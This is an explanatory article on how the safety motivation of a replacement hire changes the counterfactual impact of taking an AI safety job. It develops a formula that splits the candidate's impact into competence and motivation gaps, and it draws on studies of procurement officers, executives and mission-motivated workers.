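# How the Safety Motivation of the Replacement Hire Changes the Counterfactual Impact of a Job

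## The replacement hire and why their motives matter

The counterfactual impact of taking a job is the value of what happens if a person takes it, minus the value of what would have happened otherwise. Philosophers and careers advisers use the idea to correct the natural mistake of crediting a worker with everything the job produces. If a candidate turns a job down, the employer usually hires someone else, known as the replacement. Calculating the candidate's impact therefore means subtracting whatever good the replacement would have done.

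The comparison with a replacement matters a good deal to people who worry about catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence. This is the chance that advanced AI systems cause death or a loss of human control on a vast scale, either because someone misuses them or because they pursue aims that nobody intended. Some jobs in AI companies, in government and on technical committees directly affect that risk, and skilled people compete for them. When a nearly equal candidate is waiting, it makes little difference who gets the job only if the two would use it in much the same way. The replacement may be nearly as skilled but care far less about the risk, or judge it differently, and so use the same budget and authority for other purposes.

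### Ten lives against nine

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines a graduate called Sophie who could save ten lives a week as a doctor for a charity in the developing world. Charity jobs are competitive, so if she declines, the charity will hire somebody else. If the charity selects well, that person will be slightly less effective than Sophie, and MacAskill supposes they would save nine lives a week. Sophie's counterfactual impact is then one life a week, although it would be natural to credit her with all ten.

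The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, in *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), apologised for having been slow to correct a misleadingly simple version of the replaceability argument. Sometimes the employer can find nobody else at the same salary, so the candidate is not replaceable at all. Sometimes the best applicant is much better than the runner-up. The runner-up also takes another job, does some good there, and perhaps displaces a third person, who displaces a fourth. Benjamin Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, called this chain the Iteration Effect. The definition of counterfactual impact covers all of these cases, since "what would have happened otherwise" includes the job going unfilled and the runner-up's other career.

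Those corrections concern skill and the supply of applicants, but they don't change the more basic fact that Sophie and her replacement both want to save lives. Subtracting nine from ten makes sense because both numbers measure progress towards that shared goal, and the two doctors differ only in how fast they progress.

*Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* is an essay on a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. It is unusually open about assuming that the next-best candidate would probably have had similar values and skills. It therefore limits its advice to charity staff and to civil servants doing something uncontroversially good, such as improving public health. The advice does not extend to party politics, where the next candidate may want very different things.

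Work on AI risk falls between those two. It resembles public health in that hardly anyone favours a catastrophe. But capable people in the field disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, what would cause it and how much speed or profit to give up to avoid it, and two candidates for the same post can differ on those points as much as two politicians.

### When the replacement wants something else

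MacAskill soon drops the assumption of shared aims. Sophie's alternative to the charity is a lucrative career in which she would earn $150,000 a year and give away two-thirds of it. If she declined that job, somebody else would take it and presumably earn about as much. But most people in lucrative careers donate very little, so MacAskill concludes that nearly the whole value of Sophie's donations remains after subtracting what her replacement would give. The difference comes from what each of them would do with the salary, not from Sophie's skill at the job.

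Bernard Williams describes an older and darker case in Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. He has poor health and small children, and his wife's job supports the family but strains all of them. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that does research into chemical and biological warfare. (In MacAskill's retelling, it is a chemical weapons factory.) George says that he cannot accept because he opposes such research. The older chemist replies that the job and the laboratory will still exist if George refuses. He knows that the post would then go to a contemporary of George's who has no such scruples and would probably push the research forward harder. He is making the offer partly because this other candidate's zeal alarms him.

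Suppose the rival would advance the weapons programme by ten steps over a career, George would advance it by six purely because he is reluctant, and every step does harm. George's own work then does six steps of harm, but his counterfactual impact is to prevent four. This doesn't require him to be the better chemist, and the laboratory would surely consider him the worse hire.

Williams devised the case to attack utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences, and he doubted that George should take the job. Calculating the job's impact does not settle whether George may take it. As a model for estimating impact, the story is weak because George knows so much. He has a friend on the inside who can tell him who the replacement would be and how he would act. George also has only two options, and Williams concedes that examples of this kind arbitrarily cut off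 the alternatives. A real candidate has to guess who would be hired instead and how they would act, and can usually look for work elsewhere.

MacAskill's own example of a harmful industry is closer to ordinary employment. He supposes that Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company, again to donate her pay. The company's carbon dioxide emissions harm people all over the world. But if she had declined the job, another engineer would have taken it, so she makes people worse off only if the company emits more with her than it would have with the other engineer. MacAskill thinks this is unlikely. He suggests that she might even lead the company to emit less, because she cares that emissions hurt people and the typical petroleum engineer does not. Even if she can't, he sees no reason to expect the company to emit more because of her.

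80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) argues, in a discussion of harmful jobs in AI, that an employer's offer is some evidence that the candidate will do the work better than the next person in line, and that doing harmful work better is worse. A gifted engineer may keep more of the plant running for more of the year, and her concern about the climate would have to outweigh that for her presence to do any net good. Which effect is larger depends on how far the job lets her act on her concern. MacAskill claims only that lower emissions are possible and gives no evidence on this point. The 80,000 Hours passage on replaceability has the opposite gap, since it covers how well the candidate and the replacement would do the work but not whether they would do the same work.

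### Caring, judging and being good at the job

Safety motivation here means a concern to reduce catastrophic risk from AI that is strong enough to change what a person does at work, including when that requires some personal sacrifice. Someone who agrees that AI could be very dangerous but ships everything on schedule regardless of the risk does not have it. The definition is this narrow because "caring about the risk" is too vague to use in an estimate.

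The distinction excludes a lot of sincere people. In a survey of 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with quite different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as keeping themselves running. Knowing the term doesn't prove that someone is motivated by safety, and a person could reach the idea without having heard the term. But a concern is unlikely to guide someone's daily work if they have never looked into it, and the least concerned experts in the survey were also the least familiar with such ideas.

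Judgment here is skill in telling which actions reduce the risk. 80,000 Hours' *Notes on good judgement and how to develop it* (2020) defines it more broadly, as the ability to weigh complex information and reach calibrated conclusions. A calibrated person is right about 80% of the time when they claim to be 80% sure. The notes separate judgment from intelligence, since very bright people can be overconfident, and from expertise, since the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that many experts do not have particularly accurate judgment. They also explain why judgment matters so much in this area. A start-up founder with middling judgment can try things and watch the revenue, but an existential catastrophe, one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, can happen only once, so a person could spend a career on the wrong precautions and never find out.

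Competence is different again: it is how much good-quality work a person produces, whatever the work is for. Hiring rounds mostly test for this.

A researcher's concern about safety doesn't guarantee that her work will reduce risk, because she can misjudge its effects. Suppose she joins an AI company because she fears uncontrollable systems, and invents a training method that makes models follow instructions more reliably. The more useful models attract customers and investors, and the company builds more powerful systems sooner than it otherwise could, before anyone has learned to control them. Something like this may have happened with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the answers they prefer. 80,000 Hours notes that the method has helped to control models but has also arguably sped up the whole field.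 That doesn't mean its inventors were wrong. 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research (work on getting AI systems to do what people intend) reduces risk on balance even when it speeds up the field, though it adds that people disagree strongly about which research has done so.

A skilled engineer who is indifferent to safety might write the tests that a company uses to check its models for dangerous abilities. Her code is clean and she finishes early. She runs each test once because the specification calls for one run, and it doesn't trouble her that a model might fail on the first attempt and succeed on the tenth. An equally able colleague with safety motivation, and the judgment to see the problem, would have asked for nine more runs and had an unpleasant conversation with the manager about the delay.

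The replacement may have judgment as good as the candidate's, or better. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) explained his move to an AI company where he would help design the character of its model, Claude. He wrote that he was substantially more worried than the median person there about existential risk from misaligned AI, meaning systems with the wrong aims, and that he expected to emphasize this danger more relative to others, such as AI-powered authoritarianism. A replacement with the median view might care just as much as Carlsmith about preventing disaster but focus on a different one. Whether that would be a loss depends on which of them is right, and a candidate's confidence in their own view is weak evidence of that. A concerned candidate with poor judgment could also do worse than an indifferent replacement who simply followed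 a sensible specification.

### Three kinds of employer

The next-best candidate at a frontier AI company, one that builds the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, may not share the concern about catastrophic risk, because few people in the field these companies recruit from put this risk first. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked researchers in mid-2024 what one thing most worried them about AI. Of the 3,718 who answered, about 3% named existential risk and 4% named alignment and control. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the 3% figure was similar in universities and industry. A researcher can fear a catastrophe and still name misinformation as the bigger worry, so these figures measure priorities and don't show how many researchers are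 indifferent to catastrophic risk.

In government agencies such as the UK AI Security Institute, the next-best candidate may be an able official who puts national advantage ahead of caution, but nobody should assume so. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a majority of the national security professionals it surveyed already put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership.

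Committees at standards bodies write technical standards, usually by consensus among volunteer experts. The next volunteer may well come from a firm that pays for their time and wants a standard its products already meet.

### What an estimate has to answer

Estimating the counterfactual impact of a particular job requires answering three questions. The answers go into a formula that separates the effect of motives from the effect of skill, and taking the questions in order saves work.

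1. How much discretion does the job give? Discretion is the share of a job's output whose direction the holder, not the employer, decides. If head office dictates every setting in the petrochemical plant, Sophie's concern for the climate changes nothing there, and it hardly matters what the other engineer would have cared about.
2. Who is the replacement? George's friend could point to the man. Most candidates have to reason from the pool of likely applicants, and should allow for the chance that the post stays empty or goes to someone who cares more than they do.
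3. Does the motivation last? MacAskill himself raises the objection that colleagues may corrupt an idealist in a well-paid profession. A person who takes a ten-year post out of concern about AI, and by the third year has come to see things as the office does, will have made a difference of motive for perhaps two years of the ten.

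## Separating the motivation gap from the competence gap

The competence gap is the part of the difference in value between a candidate and her replacement that comes from how much good work each produces. The motivation gap is the part that comes from their aims and judgment. Sophie and the other charity doctor differ only in competence, while George and his rival differ almost entirely in motivation. Most real pairs of candidates differ in both, and a short formula can separate the two gaps.

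The formula is this reference's own illustration. Nobody has fitted it to data, and its numbers are inventions that keep the arithmetic simple.

### The value of one person in a job

Suppose an engineer writes tests for dangerous abilities in AI models, and her manager specifies most of them. She decides which odd results to investigate, which extra tests to run and when to raise an alarm. These choices might determine three-tenths of her output, and that share is her discretion. Many jobs offer some discretion. *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020) gives the examples of an academic who can turn her research towards important questions and a journalist who has to write plenty of dull stories but can sometimes pick a neglected subject.

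The value of person *i* in the job is:

Vᵢ = cᵢ[(1 − d)m + d·gᵢ]

| Symbol | Meaning | Candidate (i = 1) | Replacement (i = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | competence: how much good-quality work the person produces | 1 | 0.9 |
| d | discretion: the share of output whose direction the holder decides | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| m | value per unit of work that the employer directs | 10 | 10 |
| g | value per unit of work that the holder directs, given their aims and judgment | 20 | 5 |

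Values are in points, which can stand for any measure of risk reduction as long as the same one is used throughout. The formula splits a person's output into work the employer directs, worth m per unit, and work the job holder directs, worth g per unit, then multiplies their combined value by competence.

Only c and g differ between the two people, because the employer's specification, and therefore m, is the same for both. g combines aims and judgment because free work reduces risk only if the person wants it to and can tell what will. The formula assumes that competence increases the output of both kinds of work equally, and that a person's concern for safety does not affect the work the employer directs.

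MacAskill's doctors are a special case. If every unit of work is worth 10 no matter who directs it, then m, g₁ and g₂ are all 10, and the two people produce 10 and 9. The difference is 1, as it was for Sophie.

### Deriving the split

We can split the difference between V₁ and V₂ into two parts by imagining a hybrid worker with the candidate's competence and the replacement's aims and judgment. The hybrid's value is c₁[(1 − d)m + d·g₂].

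The hybrid and the replacement differ only in competence, so subtracting one from the other gives:

(c₁ − c₂)[(1 − d)m + d·g₂]

The candidate and the hybrid differ only in aims and judgment. They do the same employer-directed work equally well, so that part cancels and leaves:

c₁·d(g₁ − g₂)

Adding the two steps gives the whole difference:

V₁ − V₂ = (c₁ − c₂)[(1 − d)m + d·g₂] + c₁·d(g₁ − g₂)

The first term is the competence gap and the second is the motivation gap.

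With the numbers in the table, the candidate is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 13 points. The hybrid is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 8.5, and the replacement is worth nine-tenths of that, or 7.65. The candidate's counterfactual impact is therefore 5.35 points, of which competence accounts for 0.85 and motivation for 4.5.

If we assumed that the two people had the same motives, we would set g₂ to 20 as well. The replacement would then be worth 11.7 and the candidate's impact would be 1.3, about a quarter of the figure that allows for the difference in motives.

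### What the answer is sensitive to

The next table gives the candidate's total impact for different levels of discretion and different values of the replacement's free work, with everything else as before.

| | g₂ = −5 | g₂ = 5 | g₂ = 15 | g₂ = 20 | g₂ = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| d = 0.1 | 3.35 | 2.45 | 1.55 | 1.10 | 0.65 |
| d = 0.3 | 8.05 | 5.35 | 2.65 | 1.30 | −0.05 |
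| d = 0.5 | 12.75 | 8.25 | 3.75 | 1.50 | −0.75 |

If the job has no discretion, the replacement's motives make no difference and the candidate's impact is 1 point in every column. But when g₂ is 5, the motivation gap matters more than the competence gap once discretion exceeds about 6.5% of the job, or roughly two and a half hours of a forty-hour week if output is proportional to hours.

Discretion also increases the harm of displacing someone who would make more useful choices. At a discretion of 0.3, the candidate's impact falls to zero when the replacement's free work is worth about 24.8 points a unit, a quarter more than her own. The candidate is still more productive, but her less useful choices cancel out the benefit of her extra output.

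The result depends less on competence, at least over the range that seems likely for close competitors. In 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019), Robert Wiblin simulated pools of applicants to measure the gap between the best and the second best. When ability followed a normal distribution (a bell curve), the gap shrank as the pool grew and levelled out at about 0.3 standard deviations (a measure of spread around the average). If one standard deviation is worth a fifth of an average applicant's output, and the best of a hundred applicants is two and a half standard deviations above average, the runner-up produces about 96% as much as the winner. Setting c₂ to 0.96 lowers the candidate's impact from 5.35 to 4.84.

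The simulation gave a very different result with a log-normal distribution, in which a few people are far better than everyone else, as with incomes. The gap between the top two applicants then widened as more people applied. 80,000 Hours was very unsure which distribution describes real jobs. It also found that employers' mistakes in judging applicants shrink the gap, because the offer sometimes goes to someone the employer overrated. The candidate may even be less productive than her replacement. If the replacement is 10% more productive, the candidate's impact in the base example is still 3.65 points, all of it from motivation. The replacement would have to be about 53% more productive to cancel her advantage.

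### Points that belong to both gaps

The derivation changed competence first and motives second. Reversing the order gives a hybrid with the replacement's competence and the candidate's aims. The competence gap becomes 0.1 × 13 = 1.3 and the motivation gap becomes 0.9 × 0.3 × 15 = 4.05. The total is still 5.35, but 0.45 points move from the motivation gap to the competence gap.

Those 0.45 points come from the candidate's extra output being better directed, so they depend on both of her advantages. Economists face the same difficulty when they split gaps between groups. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) compares the joint part to a cup of instant coffee, which needs both powder and water. A method that splits the whole gap in two has to credit the joint part to whichever factor is added last. The alternative is to report the joint part separately, which here gives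 0.85 for competence, 4.05 for motivation and 0.45 for the two together.

A leftover of 0.45 in 5.35 hardly matters, but the order can make a bigger difference than that. In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) studied the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, a standard way to estimate how much of a gap between two groups comes from their measured characteristics. They applied it to the difference in death rates between men and women in 139 subsets of an intensive-care dataset. With ordinary linear regression, switching the reference sex reversed the sign of at least one component in 27 subsets, though the reversal was statistically significant in only two. Reversals were more common with more flexible statistical models. They advise analysts always to report both directions.

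The same reversal can occur here if the replacement's free work is harmful enough. Suppose half the job is discretionary and g₂ is −20. Raising the replacement's competence then makes things worse, because the harm grows faster than the good. The competence gap is −0.5 if competence is changed first and +1.5 if motivation is changed first. The motivation gap is 20 in the first order and 18 in the second. Its sign can't reverse as long as both people produce something, since it depends only on whose free work is worth more. Only the total matters to a candidate deciding whether to take the job, and it is the same in either order.

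### When a concerned person does harm

In the formula, g can be negative. For example, if a concerned person with poor judgment spends her free time on work that raises the risk, g₁ is below zero.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the usual example of safety work that may have sped up the whole AI field. According to *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, people now have the same worry about interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and about tests of models' abilities. Safety efforts can also speed up AI by drawing in talent and money or by raising awareness of what AI might do. According to the list, safety activity also contributed, to varying extents, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Its author tentatively puts the chance that the AI safety field has done more good than harm at about 60%.

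Suppose the candidate's free work is worth −10 a unit instead of 20. She is then worth 7 − 3 = 4 points in the job. The indifferent replacement is worth 7.65, so her counterfactual impact is −3.65. The competence gap is still 0.85 in her favour, but the motivation gap is now −4.5. The term "motivation gap" is a little misleading here, since her motives are fine and the problem is her judgment. If discretion rises to 0.5, her impact falls to −6.75.

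A candidate rarely knows which case she is in. She may think there is a 75% chance that her free work is worth 30 points a unit and a 25% chance that it is worth −10. The average is 20, as in the base example, so her expected impact is still 5.35. But that figure now includes a 25% chance that she leaves the world 3.65 points worse off.

The work the employer directs can also be harmful, in which case m is negative and extra competence at that work increases the harm. The estimates for frontier AI companies cover this case.

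### Counting motivation twice

Concern about risk may raise c in the formula by making a person work harder and better, and it may raise g by changing what she chooses to work on. An engineer who stays late to finish the specified tests is producing more, which raises c. If she also spends a free afternoon on a test nobody asked for, because she suspects the model would fail it, her choice of work raises g.

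In the conversation that Koehler and colleagues published, Todd says that it is hard to do research on something without really caring about it, and that people generally think researchers who care about making AI safe pick much more effective topics than those with only an intellectual interest. An employer hiring for such work therefore has good reason to select for concern about safety. If it does, its ranking of candidates already reflects motivation, and anyone who treats that ranking as a measure of competence and then adds a motivation gap counts motivation twice.

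In the same conversation, Todd says it would not be crazy for the top candidate to have twice as much impact as the marginal one. Suppose the employer tells our candidate that this is true of her. She sets c₂ to 0.5, keeps the other numbers and gets an impact of 8.75 points, with 4.25 from competence and 4.5 from motivation. But the employer was comparing impact, which includes what each person would choose to do. If she is worth 13 points and the runner-up half that, her impact is 6.5, so she has overstated it by 2.25. With g₂ still at 5, c₂ would have to be about 0.76 to match the employer's judgment, which would make the competence gap 2 points and leave the motivation gap at 4.5.

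She can avoid the error by finding out what the employer's assessment measured. A timed coding test mostly measures c. An interview about which risks matter most bears on g, and so does a trial project in which applicants choose their own question. A general remark that she was "by far the strongest candidate" could be based on either.

If the employer screened for concern about risk, the runner-up probably also passed that screen, so a g₂ of 5 is likely too low. Raising g₂ to 15 cuts the candidate's impact in the base example to 2.65 points.

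### Is replaceability too uncertain to estimate?

In its 2015 article on replaceability, 80,000 Hours objected to relying on estimates like these because it is very hard to know what would have happened if a person had turned a job down. It therefore considered the typical importance of replaceability highly uncertain. It advised people either to research the particular job closely, for instance by asking the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire them, or to focus on things they can judge more reliably. These include whether the organisation does high-impact work, whether the job suits them and whether it builds career capital (skills and connections that help later). In its guide to frontier AI companies, 80,000 Hours likewise says replaceability is usually too hard to model to count as an important factor.

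In the 2020 conversation, Todd also estimates how much replaceability reduces a person's impact. He divides their actual impact by their apparent impact, so a surgeon who appears to save a hundred lives but really adds ten has a replaceability factor of 10%. He guesses that supply and demand in the job market would make the factor about 50% on average. He sees little point in putting replaceability first, because other uncertainties about a career are much larger than 50%.

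This is good advice for someone choosing between careers in general, and the formula doesn't make the inputs less uncertain. But the formula does show that the 2015 list leaves out g₂. Whether the organisation does high-impact work is a question about m, and whether the job suits the candidate is largely a question about c₁ and c₂. Without a question about g₂, a person who followed the list would treat an indifferent rival and a like-minded one the same.

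A difference in motives can also have a larger effect than a modest discount. In the base example, Todd's factor is 5.35 divided by 13, or 41%. It would be 10% if we assumed equal motives. In George's case the factor is negative, because he seems to do six steps of harm but actually prevents four. Someone who just halved the apparent harm would conclude that he did three steps of harm.

A candidate also needs to know only whether g₂ is above or below the value at which her decision would change. Suppose her best alternative would have a counterfactual impact of 3 points. With the other numbers as in the base example, this job is better as long as the replacement's free work is worth less than about 13.7 a unit, or roughly two-thirds of what hers is worth. She can make that choice without knowing whether the true figure is 2 or 9. If the alternative is worth 5 points, the break-even value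 drops to about 6.3. Her guess of 5 is too close to that to settle the choice, so she should choose on other grounds.

Ranges show which input most deserves further research. Suppose she thinks discretion lies between 0.1 and 0.5, the replacement's free work is worth between 0 and 15 a unit, and the replacement's competence is between 0.75 and 1. Moving one input at a time from the base example gives:

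| Input | Range | Candidate's impact |
|---|---|---|
| Discretion, d | 0.1 to 0.5 | 2.45 to 8.25 |
| Replacement's free work, g₂ | 15 to 0 | 2.65 to 6.70 |
| Replacement's competence, c₂ | 1 to 0.75 | 4.50 to 6.63 |

If all three vary at once, her impact could be anywhere from 0.5 to 11.25 points. Her alternative is worth 3 points, so this range is too wide to show which option is better. But discretion has the largest effect of the three, and she can ask about it. If a former holder of the post tells her they had discretion over about half the work, the range narrows to between 2.5 and 11.25, almost all of it above 3.

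Todd's larger uncertainties still matter when the candidate compares two employers. If she has misjudged how much AI safety work of this kind reduces risk, m, g₁ and g₂ may all be wrong by the same factor. Multiplying all three by ten raises her impact to 53.5 points but leaves the proportions of the split unchanged. She can still be fairly confident that she would do more good in the post than the replacement would, but not that the post beats an alternative in a different field, because the error affects only one side of that comparison. She also sets g₁ herself, and if her judgment is poor, she will use that same judgment to estimate it. The formula also treats g₁ as constant, though her aims may change once she is in the job.

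The runner-up's other work is harder to account for, because the formula counts only what happens in the one post. It leaves out Todd's Iteration Effect, though Koehler and colleagues suggest that this can mostly be ignored when the replacement doesn't care about impact. *Replaceability with differing priorities*, an essay on career choice, treats this as a matter of degree and discounts the good that each person in the chain goes on to do by how far their priorities differ from the candidate's. If 10% of a community shares her main priority, she might count the good done by someone far along the chain at about a tenth of its value. One reader objected that people who apply for the same post are more likely than average to share its priorities, so the discount at the first step should be smaller.

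Suppose the runner-up is as concerned as the candidate and, if not hired, will do safety work elsewhere that adds 4 points. The candidate's impact inside the job is then only 1.3, but her full impact is 5.3, almost the same as the 5.35 she would have by displacing an indifferent person whose next job didn't affect the risk. The formula alone would rank these two situations very differently. If the runner-up can't find another good opening, the candidate's impact falls back to 1.3.

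## How far the holder's motives change what the job produces

A candidate can't learn much about how much discretion a job gives from a former holder's remark that it came with "a lot of freedom", because the freedom might cover only choices that hardly matter. She will learn more by asking about particular decisions.

### Listing the decisions

She starts by listing the main decisions that the holder takes part in over a year. Next she divides 100 points among them according to how much of the job's effect on risk depends on each. Then she gives the holder a share of each decision. The share is 0 if a superior, a rule or a committee fixes the outcome, and 1 if the holder settles it alone. If wₖ is the number of points for decision k and sₖ is the holder's share of it, discretion is:

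d = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / 100

Most shares fall between 0 and 1, and past disagreements are the best evidence of where. When the last holder and her manager wanted the same thing, the outcome doesn't show who decided. If they disagreed ten times and she got her way three times, her share was about 0.3.

Here is the method applied to a junior engineer who tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The points and shares are guesses for illustration.

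| Decision | What limits the engineer | Points | Share | Points × share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which abilities to test for | The head of the team decides | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| How to build and run each test | A written specification | 30 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Which odd results to follow up | Deadlines | 20 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Whether to raise an alarm | The manager may not pass it on | 10 | 0.5 | 5 |

Her discretion is 18/100, or 0.18. The head of evaluations, who runs the whole testing team, has a different list.

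| Decision | What limits the head of evaluations | Points | Share | Points × share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which abilities to test for | The company's safety policy names some | 30 | 0.7 | 21 |
| Whom to hire | Executives set the budget | 20 | 0.7 | 14 |
| How to report the results | Company lawyers review the text | 20 | 0.8 | 16 |
| Whether to release the model | Executives decide and she advises | 30 | 0.1 | 3 |

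The head's discretion comes to 0.54. With the other numbers from the base example, the junior engineer's counterfactual impact is 3.61 points and the head's is 8.83. Almost all of the difference comes from the motivation gap. The head's figure depends heavily on how often executives follow her advice about releases. If they follow it about half the time when they would have preferred something else, her share of that decision is 0.5 and her discretion rises to 0.66.

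The result depends on the points as well as the shares. Employers tend to leave junior staff the smaller choices, so giving all four decisions equal weight would raise the junior engineer's discretion to about 0.28. Hours are a poor substitute for points because an important action, such as raising an alarm, might take only ten minutes.

Someone who gives the alarm extra points because a missed warning could be disastrous should not also raise g, the value of each unit of her self-directed work, for the same reason. That would count the stakes twice. A decision can also carry many points even if both candidates would make it the same way. If both would report a plain warning sign at once, the holder has discretion over the report, but it makes no difference which of them holds the job.

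### What officials do with very little freedom

A candidate who works from the job description alone may underestimate how much discretion the job allows. Russian public procurement is a good example because its rules are unusually explicit. Best, Hjort and Szakonyi (2023), in *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness*, describe how responsibilities are divided when a school, hospital or ministry buys goods by electronic auction. The buying organisation supplies the technical documents and sets the maximum price. A five-member commission reviews the bids without knowing who made them. The procurement officer gathers the information needed to design the tender and steers the commission's review. The announcement must require a deposit from bidders, which the rules limit to between 0.5% and 5% of the maximum price. The contract goes to the lowest approved bidder.

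Who holds the post affects purchase prices, even though that description might suggest giving the officer a share of only 0.1 or 0.2 in most decisions. Best and colleagues studied 16 million purchases made between 2011 and 2016, using the text of the contracts to compare prices for the same narrowly defined item. Officers worked with 5.2 organisations on average, and organisations with 4.8 officers, so the researchers could separate the officer's effect from the organisation's. Officers and organisations together accounted for 39% of the variation in prices, and officers for about half of that.

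The study also tracked prices around some 65,000 occasions when an organisation changed officers. When an organisation switched from an officer in the worst quarter to one in the best, prices fell immediately, by 18% on average. A switch in the other direction raised prices by a similar amount. The better officers set lower maximum prices and attracted and admitted more bidders, even though the formal rules seem to give officers little freedom in these tasks.

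The 18% figure compares the best quarter of officers with the worst, so it will usually overstate the difference between two candidates on the same shortlist. It also belongs mainly to c, the competence term, because it measures how effectively officers pursued their only mandate once they had followed the rules, which was to pay the lowest price. Some of the difference could still reflect motives, since officers who take bribes have different aims from those who don't, and the price data cannot fully separate corruption from incompetence. However, Best and colleagues found some evidence that corruption was not the main cause. People in a testing post at an AI agency could plausibly also do the job very differently under a tight protocol. But nobody can judge the quality of a safety test from a price, so a weak tester may go unnoticed for longer than a weak buyer.

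The same data cast doubt on the formula's assumption that employer-directed work has the same value, m, whoever does it. For part of the period, Russia favoured domestic goods by paying winning bidders who offered foreign-made goods only 85% of their bid. Best and colleagues estimate that this policy reduced prices by 12% when the least effective quarter of officers applied it and by 0.7% when the most effective quarter did. The least effective officers had been attracting few bidders, and the policy brought in domestic firms that had stayed away. A good rule can therefore make up for some of the difference between two people, so a candidate who expects to outperform her replacement should check whether the employer has rules that would have improved the replacement's results.

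### Managers who take their habits with them

Senior executives offer better evidence than procurement officers on how much the direction of an organisation's work depends on who is in charge, because executives choose among goals, while procurement officers all pursue the same one.

Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, tracked just over 500 top managers who had each worked for at least two large American firms, for three years or more at each. The sample covered about 600 firms between 1969 and 1999. They measured how much the manager's identity helped explain each policy, such as how much debt a firm carried, after accounting for the firm's usual level, the year and the firm's current circumstances.

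Adding individual managers to the statistical model raised the share of variation explained by more than four percentage points on average. The share rose from 25% to 36% for the number of acquisitions, and from 78% to 83% for spending on research and development. Most of the improvement for acquisitions came from chief operating officers and heads of divisions, which suggests that people below the top can matter a good deal in their own areas. A head of evaluations has a roughly similar position.

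The differences between managers were substantial. A manager at the 75th percentile made about 0.9 more acquisitions a year than one at the 25th, while the average firm in the sample made 0.77. The equivalent gap in return on assets was about six percentage points.

Managers also carried habits from one firm to the next. On average, if a manager's first firm had paid out ten cents more of each dollar of earnings in dividends than expected, the second firm paid out about eight cents more. Bertrand and Schoar then repeated the analysis as if each manager had joined the second firm three years earlier than they did, and the relationship almost vanished, so the second firm had not already been behaving that way before the manager came. For capital investment, however, very little of a manager's earlier record carried over.

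Bertrand and Schoar do not claim to have measured the causal effect of managers, because firms do not hire executives at random. A board that has already decided to make acquisitions may look for an executive who likes making them, and wait for that person to arrive before it starts. The timing test cannot rule this out. However, Bertrand and Schoar report that the results barely changed when they stopped accounting for the firm's current circumstances. If firms were simply hiring managers to suit those circumstances, the effects should have grown.

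This objection matters more for counterfactual impact than for corporate finance. Suppose an AI company appoints a cautious head of evaluations because its board already wants to slow down. If she had declined, the board would probably have found another cautious person, so her own caution adds little. The differences between executives in *Managing with Style* are therefore closer to an upper limit on what one executive adds relative to the next candidate than to an estimate of it. A candidate can get some idea of whether the employer would otherwise hire someone similar by asking why the post exists and what the employer wanted to change.

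*The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk* (Schoar, Yeung and Zuo, 2020) also tracked managers who changed firms, and found that they affect a firm's exposure to systematic risk, which in finance means swings in the market as a whole. *Managerial Style and Attention* (Dessein and Santos) explains such effects theoretically, and argues that individual managers matter most in complex surroundings. Managers there cannot attend to everything, so they attend to what they know, and small differences in expertise grow into large differences in what the firm does. If that is right, it should apply strongly to AI evaluation, where a team cannot test for every danger. A head who knows biology may test thoroughly for help with making pathogens and barely test for deception, without ever deciding to neglect it, so this kind of discretion won't appear on a list of the head's decisions.

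### Working harder for a cause

None of the studies so far measured what people cared about. The economists Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak set out an influential theory of how it matters in 2005. Workers who share an organisation's mission, they argued, will work hard for modest financial incentives, while an organisation has to pay others for results. Carpenter and Gong (2016), in *Motivating Agents*, tested the idea. In the 2013 draft of their article, they write the worker's problem as choosing the effort e that maximises:

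U = w + pe + θM(e) − C(e)

Here w is a fixed wage, p is the pay for each unit of output, and C(e) is the disutility of effort. M(e) is what the work means to the worker, and θ is 1 if she agrees with the mission and −1 if she opposes it. She works until the benefit of one more unit of effort equals its disutility, so p + θM′(e) = C′(e). For the same pay, a worker who agrees with the mission therefore does more than one who opposes it.

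The effect of raising the piece rate on effort is de/dp = 1/[C″(e) − θM″(e)]. Each further unit of effort adds less meaning than the one before, so M″ is negative. That makes the denominator larger for a matched worker and smaller for a mismatched one, so extra pay raises the mismatched worker's effort more.

Carpenter and Gong recruited 207 students during the 2012 American presidential election. They had asked the students about their politics some weeks earlier, and they randomly assigned each student to spend fifteen minutes stuffing letters to independent voters in Ohio for either Barack Obama or Mitt Romney. Every student received $20, and some also received 50 cents or a dollar per letter.

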